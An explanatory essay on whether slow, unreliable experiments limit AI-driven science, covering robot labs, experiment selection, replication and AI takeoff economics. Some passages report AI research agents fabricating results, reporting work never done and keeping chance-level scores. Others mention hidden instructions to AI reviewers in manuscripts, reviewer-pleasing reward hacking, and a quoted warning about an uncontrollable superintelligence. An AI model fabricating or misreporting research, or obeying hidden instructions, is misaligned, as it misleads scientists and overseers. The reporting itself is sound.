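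Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, plans to include some autonomy in every experiment within five years (*Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale*, PNNL, 2026). In March 2026, one of its robots was carrying samples to a microscope, and a team was still assembling a self-driving laboratory for separating valuable minerals.

Some companies use AI for the work around experiments but have people do the experiments themselves. Prime Medicine, which develops gene therapies, used Benchling's AI to gather its past data, compare it with the regulator's requirements and design follow-up studies. The company says this took days instead of months. The AI then drafts instructions for a scientist, pauses while the scientist does the experiment, and continues when the data arrive. Singhal compares this to a coding agent waiting for its tests to run, though each experiment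 uses up samples and takes working days.

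## Can better reasoning reduce the number of experiments needed?

Robot laboratories mostly help by running more experiments. A better reasoner might need fewer, by choosing each one more carefully, learning more from its result, and replacing some with calculation. This is the strongest reply to the argument that slow experiments will hold research back. How many experiments better reasoning can avoid depends on what researchers in the field have already measured.

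### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei makes this reply in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He acknowledges five limits on what they could do. Cells, animals and hardware work at their own speed. Some necessary data don't exist. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Legal rules and human habits slow progress, and nothing can break the laws of physics.

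Amodei argues that most of these limits are strict at first but matter less as intelligence "routes around" them. AI might invent a cell culture to answer a question that used to require live animals, or build an instrument to collect the missing data. People already do this, as David Liu's group did when it moved protein evolution into a fast-copying virus.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as gene editing or genome sequencing, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. The same people often make several of them, which suggests the discoveries depend more on skill than luck. Some also seem to have come later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei concludes from this that powerful AI could make such discoveries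 at least ten times as often.

CRISPR is weaker evidence than it appears that better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed. Biologists saw the repeated DNA sequences in the 1980s but did not confirm by experiment that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007. Nobody could have learned this just by reasoning about the first papers, although a better thinker might have tried the experiment sooner. Some scientists' repeated success may also reflect the money and staff that fame attracts, though Amodei notes that many of the successful projects were small and poorly supported.

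Amodei doesn't claim that thinking can replace experiments entirely. He doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because researchers must repeat some experiments and redesign some hardware an "irreducible" number of times.

Better ideas can also make the necessary experiments smaller. Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so detecting any benefit takes many patients. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, because the number needed falls with the square of the effect. If the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib needed 80 patients instead of 320, enrolment might take six or seven months instead of 26, and the whole phase about 20 months instead of 39. Regulators might still want more patients to check for rare side effects, and each patient would still need a year of treatment.

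### Choosing the next experiment

Software can already choose experiments using Bayesian optimisation. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a natural starting point when each test is expensive. The software builds a statistical model that predicts the result of every possible test and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks a test that looks promising or would reduce the uncertainty, and updates the model with the result.

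Suppose a chemist wants the temperature that gives the highest yield, and has measured 30 percent at 40°C and 50 percent at 80°C. The model assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields, so its prediction is fairly certain for 85°C and much less certain for 100°C. The table shows its predictions for three possible tests. The expected gain is the average improvement on the best yield so far, counting any result below 50 percent as no improvement.

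| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (standard deviation) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60°C | 40 percent | 5 points | 0.04 points |
| 85°C | 51 percent | 2 points | 1.4 points |
| 100°C | 45 percent | 10 points | 2.0 points |

The software chooses 100°C because the yield there could be much higher than 50 percent, even though it predicts a lower yield than at 85°C. If the test gives 58 percent, the model raises its predictions for nearby temperatures, reduces their uncertainty, and recalculates the expected gains.

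This method finds the best setting without necessarily explaining why it works best. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes it from methods that choose experiments to learn about a system. For example, an AI could assign a probability to each of many competing hypotheses and run the experiment that would best tell them apart.

Finding the right explanation takes a minimum number of tests, however good the reasoning. If each test has two possible outcomes, n tests can distinguish at most 2ⁿ explanations. Three well-chosen tests could therefore find the right one among eight, while testing them one at a time could take seven. For a million equally likely explanations, even a perfect reasoner needs about 20 tests. Better reasoning can reduce that number by using published evidence to rule out explanations in advance, and tests with four possible outcomes could cut it to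 ten. These figures assume that the true explanation is on the list and that the tests have no random error, which would require repeating them.

### How many tests this saves

Researchers measure this reduction with the acceleration factor, which is the number of tests needed to reach a target without the method, divided by the number needed with it. If choosing at random takes 60 tests to reach a certain yield and using the software takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6.

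*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published comparisons from chemistry and materials science and also found a median of six. The values ranged from 1.3 to 100 and tended to be higher when researchers had more settings to adjust. The method's advantage over random testing, measured by the best result found so far, peaked after about 10 to 20 experiments for each adjustable setting, and then random testing began to catch up.

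Most of these comparisons were with random testing, which is a low standard because chemists don't choose at random. If an experienced chemist would have needed 30 tests to reach the same yield, software that took ten would be three times as efficient, not six. In one simple comparison, where only the temperature varied, people needed 13 or 14 tests and the software needed ten, a factor of 1.3.

In a harder comparison, 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser each tried to improve the same reaction. The chemists' yields were 15 percent higher over the first five experiments, presumably because of their knowledge of chemistry. By the 15th experiment the software was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. This is good evidence that choosing experiments carefully reduces the number needed, even compared with experts' choices, at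 least when the options are fixed in advance.

The acceleration factor also depends on the target. In one search for tough mechanical structures, the software needed 18 times fewer experiments than a systematic grid to reach the grid's best result, and 56 times fewer to reach the software's own best result. Adesiji and colleagues examined 111 publications on self-driving laboratories and found that only about 40 percent compared their method with anything else. Laboratories may also be more likely to publish favorable comparisons than unfavorable ones.

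Running fewer tests doesn't always save time. A laboratory that runs 60 tests on one plate may finish sooner than one that runs ten in sequence, using earlier results to choose each new test. Laboratories usually compromise by choosing tests in batches, as OpenAI and Ginkgo did. Choosing tests based on earlier results is most valuable when each test uses up something scarce, such as a rare sample or a trained animal.

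### Do language models choose better?

The software in these comparisons uses statistics but no knowledge of chemistry. Language models are trained on much of the chemical literature, so they might be expected to choose better experiments. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested this with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used seven sets of experiments that other laboratories had already completed, so they could look up the result of each test a model chose.

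Each model chose ten batches of three to ten tests and was scored on a scale where random choice is 0 and the best statistical method is 1. Averaged over the seven problems, no version of any model reliably beat the statistical methods, though the models beat the best one on two problems. To measure how much chemical knowledge helped, Akke and colleagues gave some models the same problem with the chemicals renamed as cars, trees and animals. Knowing the real chemistry saved about one batch out of ten on average, but the uncertainty was large enough that it might have saved none.

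The models did poorly partly because they kept choosing tests similar to those they had already seen. They mentioned exploring in 92 percent of their written reasoning, but what they said about it had little connection to how much they explored. When Akke and colleagues hid the list of earlier results and let a model learn about them only through a statistical tool, its choices became much more varied. This suggests that a practical approach is to have the language model supply knowledge and a statistical method choose the tests.

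The study tested models older than the best ones available now, and it compared them with statistical methods, not with chemists. In machine-learning research, TasteVal found that Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with less than half the computing, so newer models may also choose better in chemistry. The study also had models choose from a fixed list of options, so it couldn't test whether they can invent a new kind of experiment, which is what Amodei cares about most.

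### Predicting protein shapes

Calculation can sometimes replace an experiment. The best example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Finding one protein's shape in the laboratory could take months or years. Since 2020, AlphaFold has predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments can measure them. Amodei points out that it solved a problem that decades of physics-based modelling had not.

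DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 experimentally determined protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists have been filling since 1971. The archive suited the task unusually well because every entry contains the same kind of data, the positions of a protein's atoms, and the amino-acid sequence largely determines those positions. Biologists had also organised regular contests in which programs predicted structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published, so researchers could tell when a program worked.

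AlphaFold makes a great many experiments unnecessary, but it became possible only after half a century of earlier ones. It also predicts only a protein's shape, which helps chemists design a drug that fits the protein but doesn't show whether the drug will help a patient.

### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists hope to do the same for whole cells. In Perturb-seq experiments, they switch individual genes off or on in thousands of cells and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. A "virtual cell" is a model that would predict these results, so that researchers could try thousands of changes on a computer and test only the most promising in the laboratory. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven models, and none did better than deliberately simple methods.

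The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual contest for such models. In 2025 it measured the effects of switching off 300 genes in human stem cells, kept some of the results secret and asked teams to predict them. More than 1,200 teams submitted entries. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models didn't consistently beat simple baselines, though they improved at tasks such as telling the effects of different genes apart. Almost every model had a higher average error across all genes than the baseline.

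A model can score highly without predicting the effects of an experiment well. *The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) tested GEARS, an established prediction model, on 509 genes whose effects it had not seen. The correlation between predicted and measured gene activity was 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. But switching off one gene usually changes the activity of only tens or hundreds of the thousands of genes that biologists measure, so a model that predicts no change is right about most of them. When Gao compared only the changes, the correlation fell to 0.076. Predicting the same average change whichever gene was switched off scored 0.267.

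Gao raised the model's score to about 0.22 by training it on the changes themselves and using results from similar genes, but this was still below the average. Gao also calculated that the model could score 0.592 if it were always told which past experiments most resembled the new one. Existing data therefore contain much more information than the model uses, and better reasoning might extract some of it without new experiments. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says "the jury is still out" on this kind of prediction, because the models do better on some newer measures.

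Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *AmbiModBench* that the number of training examples alone did not show where predictions would be reliable. It mattered more whether the examples included genes similar to the one in question, and whether similar genes had similar effects. In one type of cell, a simple model was 2.31 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether a gene's activity would rise or fall than using the average response as the prediction, but in another it did no better.

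The 2026 contest was closer to what biologists need. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict responses in six types of cell without seeing any response measured in those cells during the contest. Such predictions matter because some diseased or rare cells can't be grown for experiments at all. Teams could use any other data they had. Illumina (2026), which makes DNA sequencing machines, won and credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a very large collection of measurements. According to DeepTech深科技's Chinese report on the contest, *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers. For now, the best predictions of cell experiments still seem to depend on doing many other experiments.

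### Replacing costly measurements with cheap ones

A model could reduce the number of expensive measurements without replacing the whole experiment. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* proposes an AI agent for a laboratory that 3D-prints metal parts. The agent would use a cheap measurement to predict the result of an expensive one, and make the expensive one only when the prediction was too uncertain.

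For example, engineers can measure a metal's hardness quickly by pressing a point into it. Measuring tensile strength takes longer because they have to cut a sample and pull it until it breaks. Within one family of alloys, harder metal is usually stronger, so engineers can often estimate strength from hardness. But hidden pores can make a part break early without changing its hardness, so the agent would have to recognise when that estimate might be wrong.

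Suppose a hardness test costs $10 and a tensile test costs $100. Testing the strength of 100 samples directly would cost $10,000. If the agent tested the hardness of all 100 and could confidently predict the strength of 80, it would need tensile tests for only 20, and the total would be $3,000. The saving is reduced in a small project because the laboratory first has to test many samples both ways to learn how hardness relates to strength. The agent is so far only a design. The savings depend on whether it estimates its own uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent would skip the tests it most needed. Its developers plan to test the accuracy of these estimates.

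### Finding what nobody was looking for

In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that mould had contaminated a plate of bacteria and that the bacteria around it had died, because the mould was making penicillin. Fleming wasn't looking for a drug, so some scientists doubt that an automated laboratory would have made the discovery. They imagine a laboratory that engineers bacteria to make a useful chemical and scores each design by its yield. If one design produced a new antibiotic, the antibiotic would kill the bacteria and the yield would be zero. The software would treat the design as a failure and avoid similar ones.

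*The Prepared Mind*, an essay on robot laboratories, gives an example from 1958. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were showing spots of light to anaesthetised cats and recording from single cells in the part of the brain that handles vision. For about a month, nothing they tried made the cells fire. Then a cell fired rapidly as they slid a new glass slide into the projector. It was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge, and only at certain angles. This was the first evidence that such cells detect edges, which other laboratories with better equipment had missed, and it contributed to a Nobel Prize.

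The essay argues that a laboratory designed to remove every deviation from its protocol would also prevent accidents like this one. It cites the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who found that search programs that look for novelty sometimes reach a difficult goal that programs aiming directly at it never reach.

But software that predicts the result of every experiment can also detect surprises. In the temperature example, the model predicted a yield of 45 percent at 100°C, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A yield of zero would be 4.5 standard deviations below the prediction, which should almost never happen by chance if the model is sound. The software could flag that result for investigation instead of just avoiding similar conditions. The agent in Google's VERID tests did something similar when it investigated the odd readings from one pipette channel.

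The laboratory would also need to measure more than its target. Zero yield alone can't distinguish an antibiotic from a blocked pipette, but a count of living cells would at least show that the bacteria had died. Hubel and Wiesel noticed their cell's response because they had connected the electrode to a loudspeaker and were listening while they changed slides. An automated laboratory that recorded the cell only while a spot was on the screen would have missed the response.

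Following up surprising results also takes experiments, which is why people ignore many of them too. If a laboratory runs 10,000 tests and 1 percent fail because of a fault, it will have about 100 odd results to explain. Even if one of them is a discovery as important as penicillin, the laboratory can find it only by repeating most of the others.

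## How can an experimental finding be checked?

Researchers have to confirm expected results as well as surprising ones. A programmer can usually check code by running it, and a program like Lean can check a proof line by line. Experimenters rarely have such an easy check, so if AI helps them produce more findings, someone also has to do more laboratory work to confirm them.

### What a positive result shows

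If a program passes a test, it does what the test requires on that input and will usually do so again when the test is rerun. A positive experimental result is less certain. Measurements are noisy, so a useless drug can look effective because the treated cells happened to be healthier. The control can also be wrong. This is a comparison sample that should get everything except the treatment. If the drug is dissolved in alcohol and the control cells get plain water, the alcohol may cause the difference.

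Even a real effect can have a different cause from the one the researchers propose. The beads in the Robin project glow only in acid, such as that in a cell's digestive compartments, so brighter cells should have swallowed more beads. In principle, a drug could also brighten the cells by making those compartments more acidic. Repeating the test would give the same bright cells in either case, so researchers would need a different test to tell the two explanations apart, such as one with beads that glow regardless of acid.

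*Autonomous Research Agents* calls the difference between what AI systems claim and what anyone can confirm the "verification gap". It ranks eight kinds of check by how hard they are to pass with a wrong answer. Proof checkers come first, followed by software tests, then physical experiments and simulations. Expert judgement is sixth, and a model's opinion of its own work is last. Physical experiments rank high because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI is. But an assay shows only whether an outcome occurred, so an agent can follow a correct protocol, get a real measurement and still invent an explanation for it.

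*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, describes AI agents that reached the correct answer in simulated physics experiments while defending a wrong mechanism. An experiment's outcome can also be uncertain when an instrument's readings need interpretation, as A-Lab's correction showed.

Many AI research systems leave outsiders little to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 of them and found that 83 percent had public code, but only 38 percent had public random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. Of the nine that ran the whole research loop on their own, only one had its loop validated by a physical experiment, and that system predates language models. The sample is small and mostly covers research done on computers, where checking should be easiest.

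### How many positive results are real?

Even careful experimenters get many false positives if most of their hypotheses are false. The false-positive rate is the chance that an experiment gives a positive result when the hypothesis is false, and researchers usually accept 5 percent. Power is the chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is true, and a common target is 80 percent.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. It detects 80 percent of those, or 40. Of the 950 false ones, 5 percent test positive, which adds about 48. The laboratory has about 88 positive results, of which 40, or about 46 percent, are true. If only ten of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, it would have about 58 positive results, of which eight would be true.

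| True hypotheses per 1,000 | Real positives | False positives | Share of positives that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64 percent |
| 50 | 40 | 47.5 | 46 percent |
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 14 percent |

The experiments are equally good in all three rows, and only the quality of the hypotheses differs. This matters for AI because generating hypotheses now takes very little effort. Suppose the laboratory in the middle row lets an AI system add 1,000 hypotheses, of which ten are true. First tests double to 2,000 and positive results to confirm rise from about 88 to 145, but the real effects among them rise only from 40 to 48.

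Repeating every positive experiment removes most of the false positives. In the middle row, about 34 results would be positive again, 32 of them real. In the bottom row, about nine would be positive again, six of them real. Counting both rounds, the laboratory would run about 34 experiments per confirmed real effect in the middle row and about 165 in the bottom row.

AI that proposed better hypotheses would instead reduce the number of experiments needed per confirmed effect. With 100 true hypotheses per 1,000, the laboratory would need only about 18. Whether AI adds to or reduces the laboratory's work therefore depends on whether its ideas are better than the ones people would have tested anyway. The evidence from machine learning isn't encouraging so far, since the main weakness of AI proposals in the IdeaTaste study was their low chance of success.

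The 5 percent rate also assumes that the researcher analyses each experiment once. Someone who tries 20 independent analyses of a useless drug has a 64 percent chance that at least one will be positive. An AI agent can run that many in minutes, and *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that a typical system keeps no record of the analyses it discards. The agents in InnovationEval similarly kept scores that were good by chance.

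### Repeating experiments in cancer biology

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which measured how well published laboratory findings replicate. The team selected 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. Outside reviewers approved each protocol and analysis plan before the experiments began, so the team couldn't adjust them after seeing the data. The team aimed for samples large enough to have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

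Between 2013 and 2020, the team completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Researchers don't agree on a definition of a successful replication, so the team used five yes-or-no criteria and counted an effect as replicated if it met at least three. By that standard, 39 of 97 positive effects (40 percent) replicated, as did 12 of 15 findings of no effect (80 percent). The overall rate was 46 percent, which matches the worked example by coincidence. The median positive effect was 85 percent smaller in the replication than in the original paper.

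A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because the second laboratory may have lacked some of the first one's skill or materials. People also tend to look for such differences only after a failure. In one study of bone cancer cells, reviewers raised no concern when the team proposed using different cell lines from the original ones, but blamed the cell lines after the results differed. A successful replication isn't conclusive either, since both experiments may share the same design flaw.

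*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains why a team that set out to repeat 193 experiments finished only about a quarter of them. None of the experiments was described in enough detail for the team to repeat it without asking the original authors. For about a third of the experiments, the authors didn't reply or gave no help. Two-thirds of the protocols that the team started needed changes along the way, even though experts had already reviewed them. In one case the team waited more than a year for a legal agreement to borrow a piece of DNA, then made its own.

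Each replication took 197 weeks on average, or nearly four years. Designing and reviewing the protocol, analysing the data, and writing and reviewing the report took 95 of those weeks. AI could shorten these stages considerably. But preparing and running the experiments took the other 102 weeks, so replication would have been less than twice as fast even if the other stages had taken no time.

Other fields have similar results. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes SCORE, a project in which 865 researchers assessed research in social and behavioural science. Teams tried to replicate 164 papers with new data and succeeded with 49 percent of them. The effects in the new data were less than half as large as the original ones.

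*Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021), a commentary on the cancer project, compares laboratory research to a "diagnostic machine" that selects ideas for clinical trials. Many of the findings it lets through don't replicate, but Kane and Kimmelman point out that nobody knows how often it rejects real effects. In their worked example, a laboratory with 50 true hypotheses misses ten in the first round and eight more in the second. Stricter testing of AI's ideas would therefore also discard some good ones, unless laboratories ran larger experiments.

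### How accurate are research reports written by AI?

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research question and writes reports on what it finds. It works for up to 12 hours, and in an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. To measure its accuracy, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing Kosmos's code or sources. The scientists confirmed 79.4 percent of them.

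The accuracy of Kosmos's statements depended on their type. Scientists could reproduce 85.5 percent of the statements based on data analysis and confirm 82.1 percent of those based on the literature. When Kosmos combined the two to interpret a finding, only 57.9 percent of its statements were accurate. This last figure is uncertain because, judging by the percentages, there were only 19 such statements. But they are also the statements most likely to explain why something happened.

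One of the company's own examples shows how such an error can arise. Kosmos analyzed a dataset of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. Human researchers had reached much the same conclusion about recycling. But the dataset recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast cells were making it, so it couldn't rule out new production, as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge.

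About seven of every 34 Kosmos statements would be wrong, and a reader wouldn't know which. The scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one run did about six months of their own research, so checking every statement could still be worthwhile. The test also comes from the system's developers, and a statement can agree with the data or the literature and still be false.

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) independently checked three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation and cancer by comparing each proposed gene set with thousands of random sets. Such comparisons are needed because large datasets contain many patterns that look meaningful by chance. One hypothesis was that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicted how strongly cells respond to radiation. The data covered only four cell types, and about three-quarters of random five-gene sets correlated equally strongly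 with the response. A 12-gene predictor of prostate cancer recurrence beat 98 percent of random sets on one measure but did not stand out on another.

Nusrat and Nusrat considered the third hypothesis, which concerned a gene called CDO1, well supported. Of 10,000 random genes, only about 39 (0.39 percent) had activity that correlated with the radiation response at least as strongly as CDO1's. But if Kosmos found CDO1 by searching through thousands of genes, a match this good isn't surprising. Nusrat and Nusrat also used the same data as Kosmos, so a test on new cells would be much better evidence.

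Agents that run their own computational experiments have sometimes done much worse. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers written by AI agents, summarises the earlier evidence. MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, found fabricated or invalid results in about 80 percent of the cases inspected. A 2026 study recorded 114 integrity failures, most of which involved work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records. *Beyond fabrication* cautions that nearly all such evidence comes from expert reviewers or a single AI judge. These failures can't be compared directly with Kosmos's 79.4 percent, because Kosmos analysed data that people had already collected.

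Newer agents are more competent but can still draw conclusions that their evidence doesn't support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents debugged their own software and ran hundreds of experiments with little help. One of the two projects was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The human expert mainly criticised the agent's paper for generalising too far from limited experiments. The agent's own final review had warned against reading too much into one of its negative results, so the agent could recognise this kind of weakness but still didn't produce a paper the expert would accept.

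### Could AI slow science down?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI could increase the number of papers while slowing the growth of understanding. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900. Progress is much harder to measure, but by several measures it has been steady or slowing. For example, scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones.

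Narayanan and Kapoor think that publishing too many papers may be a cause. A scientist can read only so many papers a year, and as the number grows, people rely more on famous work and overlook new ideas. Universities also reward researchers for publishing more papers, which gives them a reason to choose safe projects. If so, AI would make things worse by helping everyone write more. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

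Errors in research code can go unnoticed because peer reviewers rarely examine it and, unlike a commercial product, it usually has no customers to complain about bugs. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields even before generative AI. A 2016 study found that a fifth of genetics papers contained Excel errors, some because the program had turned gene names into dates.

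AI might also keep a wrong theory in use longer by making its predictions accurate enough. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept adding small circles to the planets' paths, and their model predicted the planets' positions very well. The model with the Sun at the centre was about equally accurate, but it was much simpler and explained the motion better. A system designed only to improve predictions would have gained little by switching to it.

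There is some evidence that AI narrows research, though the narrowing is small. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent as AI spread. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the study doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output.

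How much the argument should worry people depends on why progress slowed. If too many papers are the cause, AI that writes more of them will do harm. If the remaining problems are harder, more thinking should help. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that harder problems are the main cause, because new tools keep opening up new fields with easy discoveries. They admit that the measures of progress are flawed, since one measure doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive.

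### Can AI do the checking?

AI could also find errors faster than people. Narayanan and Kapoor agree and mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use AI to look for mistakes in papers. They expect such tools to help only if they become reliable and journals and funders reward people for finding errors.

The easiest check to automate is repeating an analysis on the original data, which is software work. In SCORE, researchers got at least approximately the same result 91 percent of the time when they had a paper's data and code, and 38 percent of the time when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. AI agents have already nearly solved CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can repeat an analysis using a paper's data and code, so they could soon do this for every paper that shares both. But data were available for only 24 percent of the 600 papers that SCORE assessed.

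AI could also test whether a conclusion depends on one analyst's choices. For each of 100 papers, SCORE asked at least five analysts to examine the data in their own way, and 74 percent of the analyses reached the original conclusion. Projects like this need hundreds of volunteers, but an agent could run many analyses of every new dataset, much as Robin does.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes two tests of how well AI can audit AI. Its developers took 50 claims from each of several AI-written reports, including one by Kosmos, altered half of the claims, and gave them all to an AI auditor along with the research records. They also gave machine-learning researchers a paper with planted errors to see whether an AI auditor helped find them. An auditor that does well on these tests can catch claims that contradict the records, but it might still miss a badly designed experiment whose records are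 accurate.

AI auditors may also share the weaknesses of the systems they check. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that a writing system trained to please an AI reviewer can learn the reviewer's preferences instead of becoming more accurate. Authors can also hide instructions to the reviewer in a manuscript. Human oversight has limits too. In one study the survey describes, people who saw only a coding agent's output never got it to complete the whole task, because they couldn't tell where the errors came from. Letting them see the code solved the problem.

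Checks on existing data can't show whether an effect will appear again in a new experiment. AI could still help by predicting which findings are unlikely to replicate, so that laboratories repeat those first. In SCORE, people predicted the outcome of replications correctly 76 to 78 percent of the time, while none of three automated methods was consistently accurate. SCORE began in 2019, and today's language models may do better.

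Robot laboratories could make the experiments themselves easier to repeat. The cancer project struggled because papers described their methods incompletely, but a robot's instructions are a complete list of its movements, volumes and times. A second laboratory with the same machines could run them without asking the authors for missing details. If both laboratories also shared a badly calibrated instrument model or faulty analysis software, they would get the same wrong answer.

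## What do slow experiments imply for the speed of AI takeoff?

Slow experiments, scarce laboratory skill and unreliable findings hold back research on physical things. AI research mostly avoids these problems because it works on programs and data. Evidence about laboratories is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI itself could improve, though a much better one to how fast AI could change medicine, materials and the wider economy.

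### Which kinds of progress need a laboratory?

The fastest forecasts begin with a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of chips stays fixed. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also describes an "AI-technology" explosion, in which AI designs better chips as well, and a "full-stack" explosion, in which it also produces more of them. Both would start more gradually than the software version but could become very fast, and both remain possible even if software progress soon stalls.

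The table is a rough guide to where each kind of progress gets its experiments and what probably limits it.

| Kind of progress | Where the experiments happen | Likely limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | On computers | Chips for test runs, and the time it takes to train a model |
| Chip technology | On computers, then in chip factories | Making and testing each new design |
| More chips and robots | Factories and building sites | Construction, machinery, materials and power |
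| Medicine and materials | Laboratories and clinics | Living cells, patients, skilled staff and equipment |
| The wider economy | Workplaces | Investment, rules and how fast organisations change |

Slow laboratories don't prevent a software intelligence explosion by themselves. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that automated researchers would only need to be able to do machine-learning research on a computer. The essay imagines more than 100,000 times as many researchers as a leading AI company employs, and expects them to multiply effective compute by 100,000 (five orders of magnitude) or more in a year. Better algorithms were then adding about half an order of magnitude per year, so this would be a decade of algorithmic progress. Whether these researchers would have enough chips for their experiments is disputed, but that limit is separate from the slowness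 of laboratory work such as growing cells.

Laboratories would still matter indirectly, because a model can't learn from measurements that nobody has made. The best entries in the 2026 contest to predict how cells respond all used data from real experiments. A software explosion could therefore produce AI that is very good at programming, mathematics and planning but not much better at predicting what a new drug will do in a patient.

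That gap might not make an AI trained entirely inside a data centre safe. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who invented the method of training language models on human ratings, argues that people could still have very little chance of competing with such a system or controlling it. He gives a one in three chance that, on the current path, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

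### When would AI progress sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) works out how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. Even fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because progress could still slow down if each improvement made the next one much harder to find.

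Their model is a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The model measures algorithms by their efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a model to the same level. The computing needed to match GPT-2's training score, for example, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The loop sustains itself if

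return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with that of research effort, which includes staff and experiment compute. Efficiency and effort each grew about threefold per year, so they set the return at 1. This means that whenever efficiency doubles, research effort must also double to keep progress at the same rate.

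They estimate the capability gained from efficiency with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used at Anthropic. They assume that better algorithms help a model exactly as much as more computing does. Under that assumption, past models imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

Almost no data exist on how much research effort each point adds, but the loop sustains itself if each point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach that threshold if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

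The 15 percent comes from comparing AI's help with the growing difficulty of research. Suppose efficiency doubles, which adds 4.5 points and makes further research twice as hard. If each point adds 15 percent to research effort, effort rises about 1.9-fold, almost enough to offset the added difficulty. If each point adds only 9 percent, effort rises about 1.5-fold, and progress slows unless the company hires people or buys chips.

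Cunningham and colleagues in fact estimate the recent value at 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop wasn't yet sustaining itself.

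### Does the 9 percent still hold?

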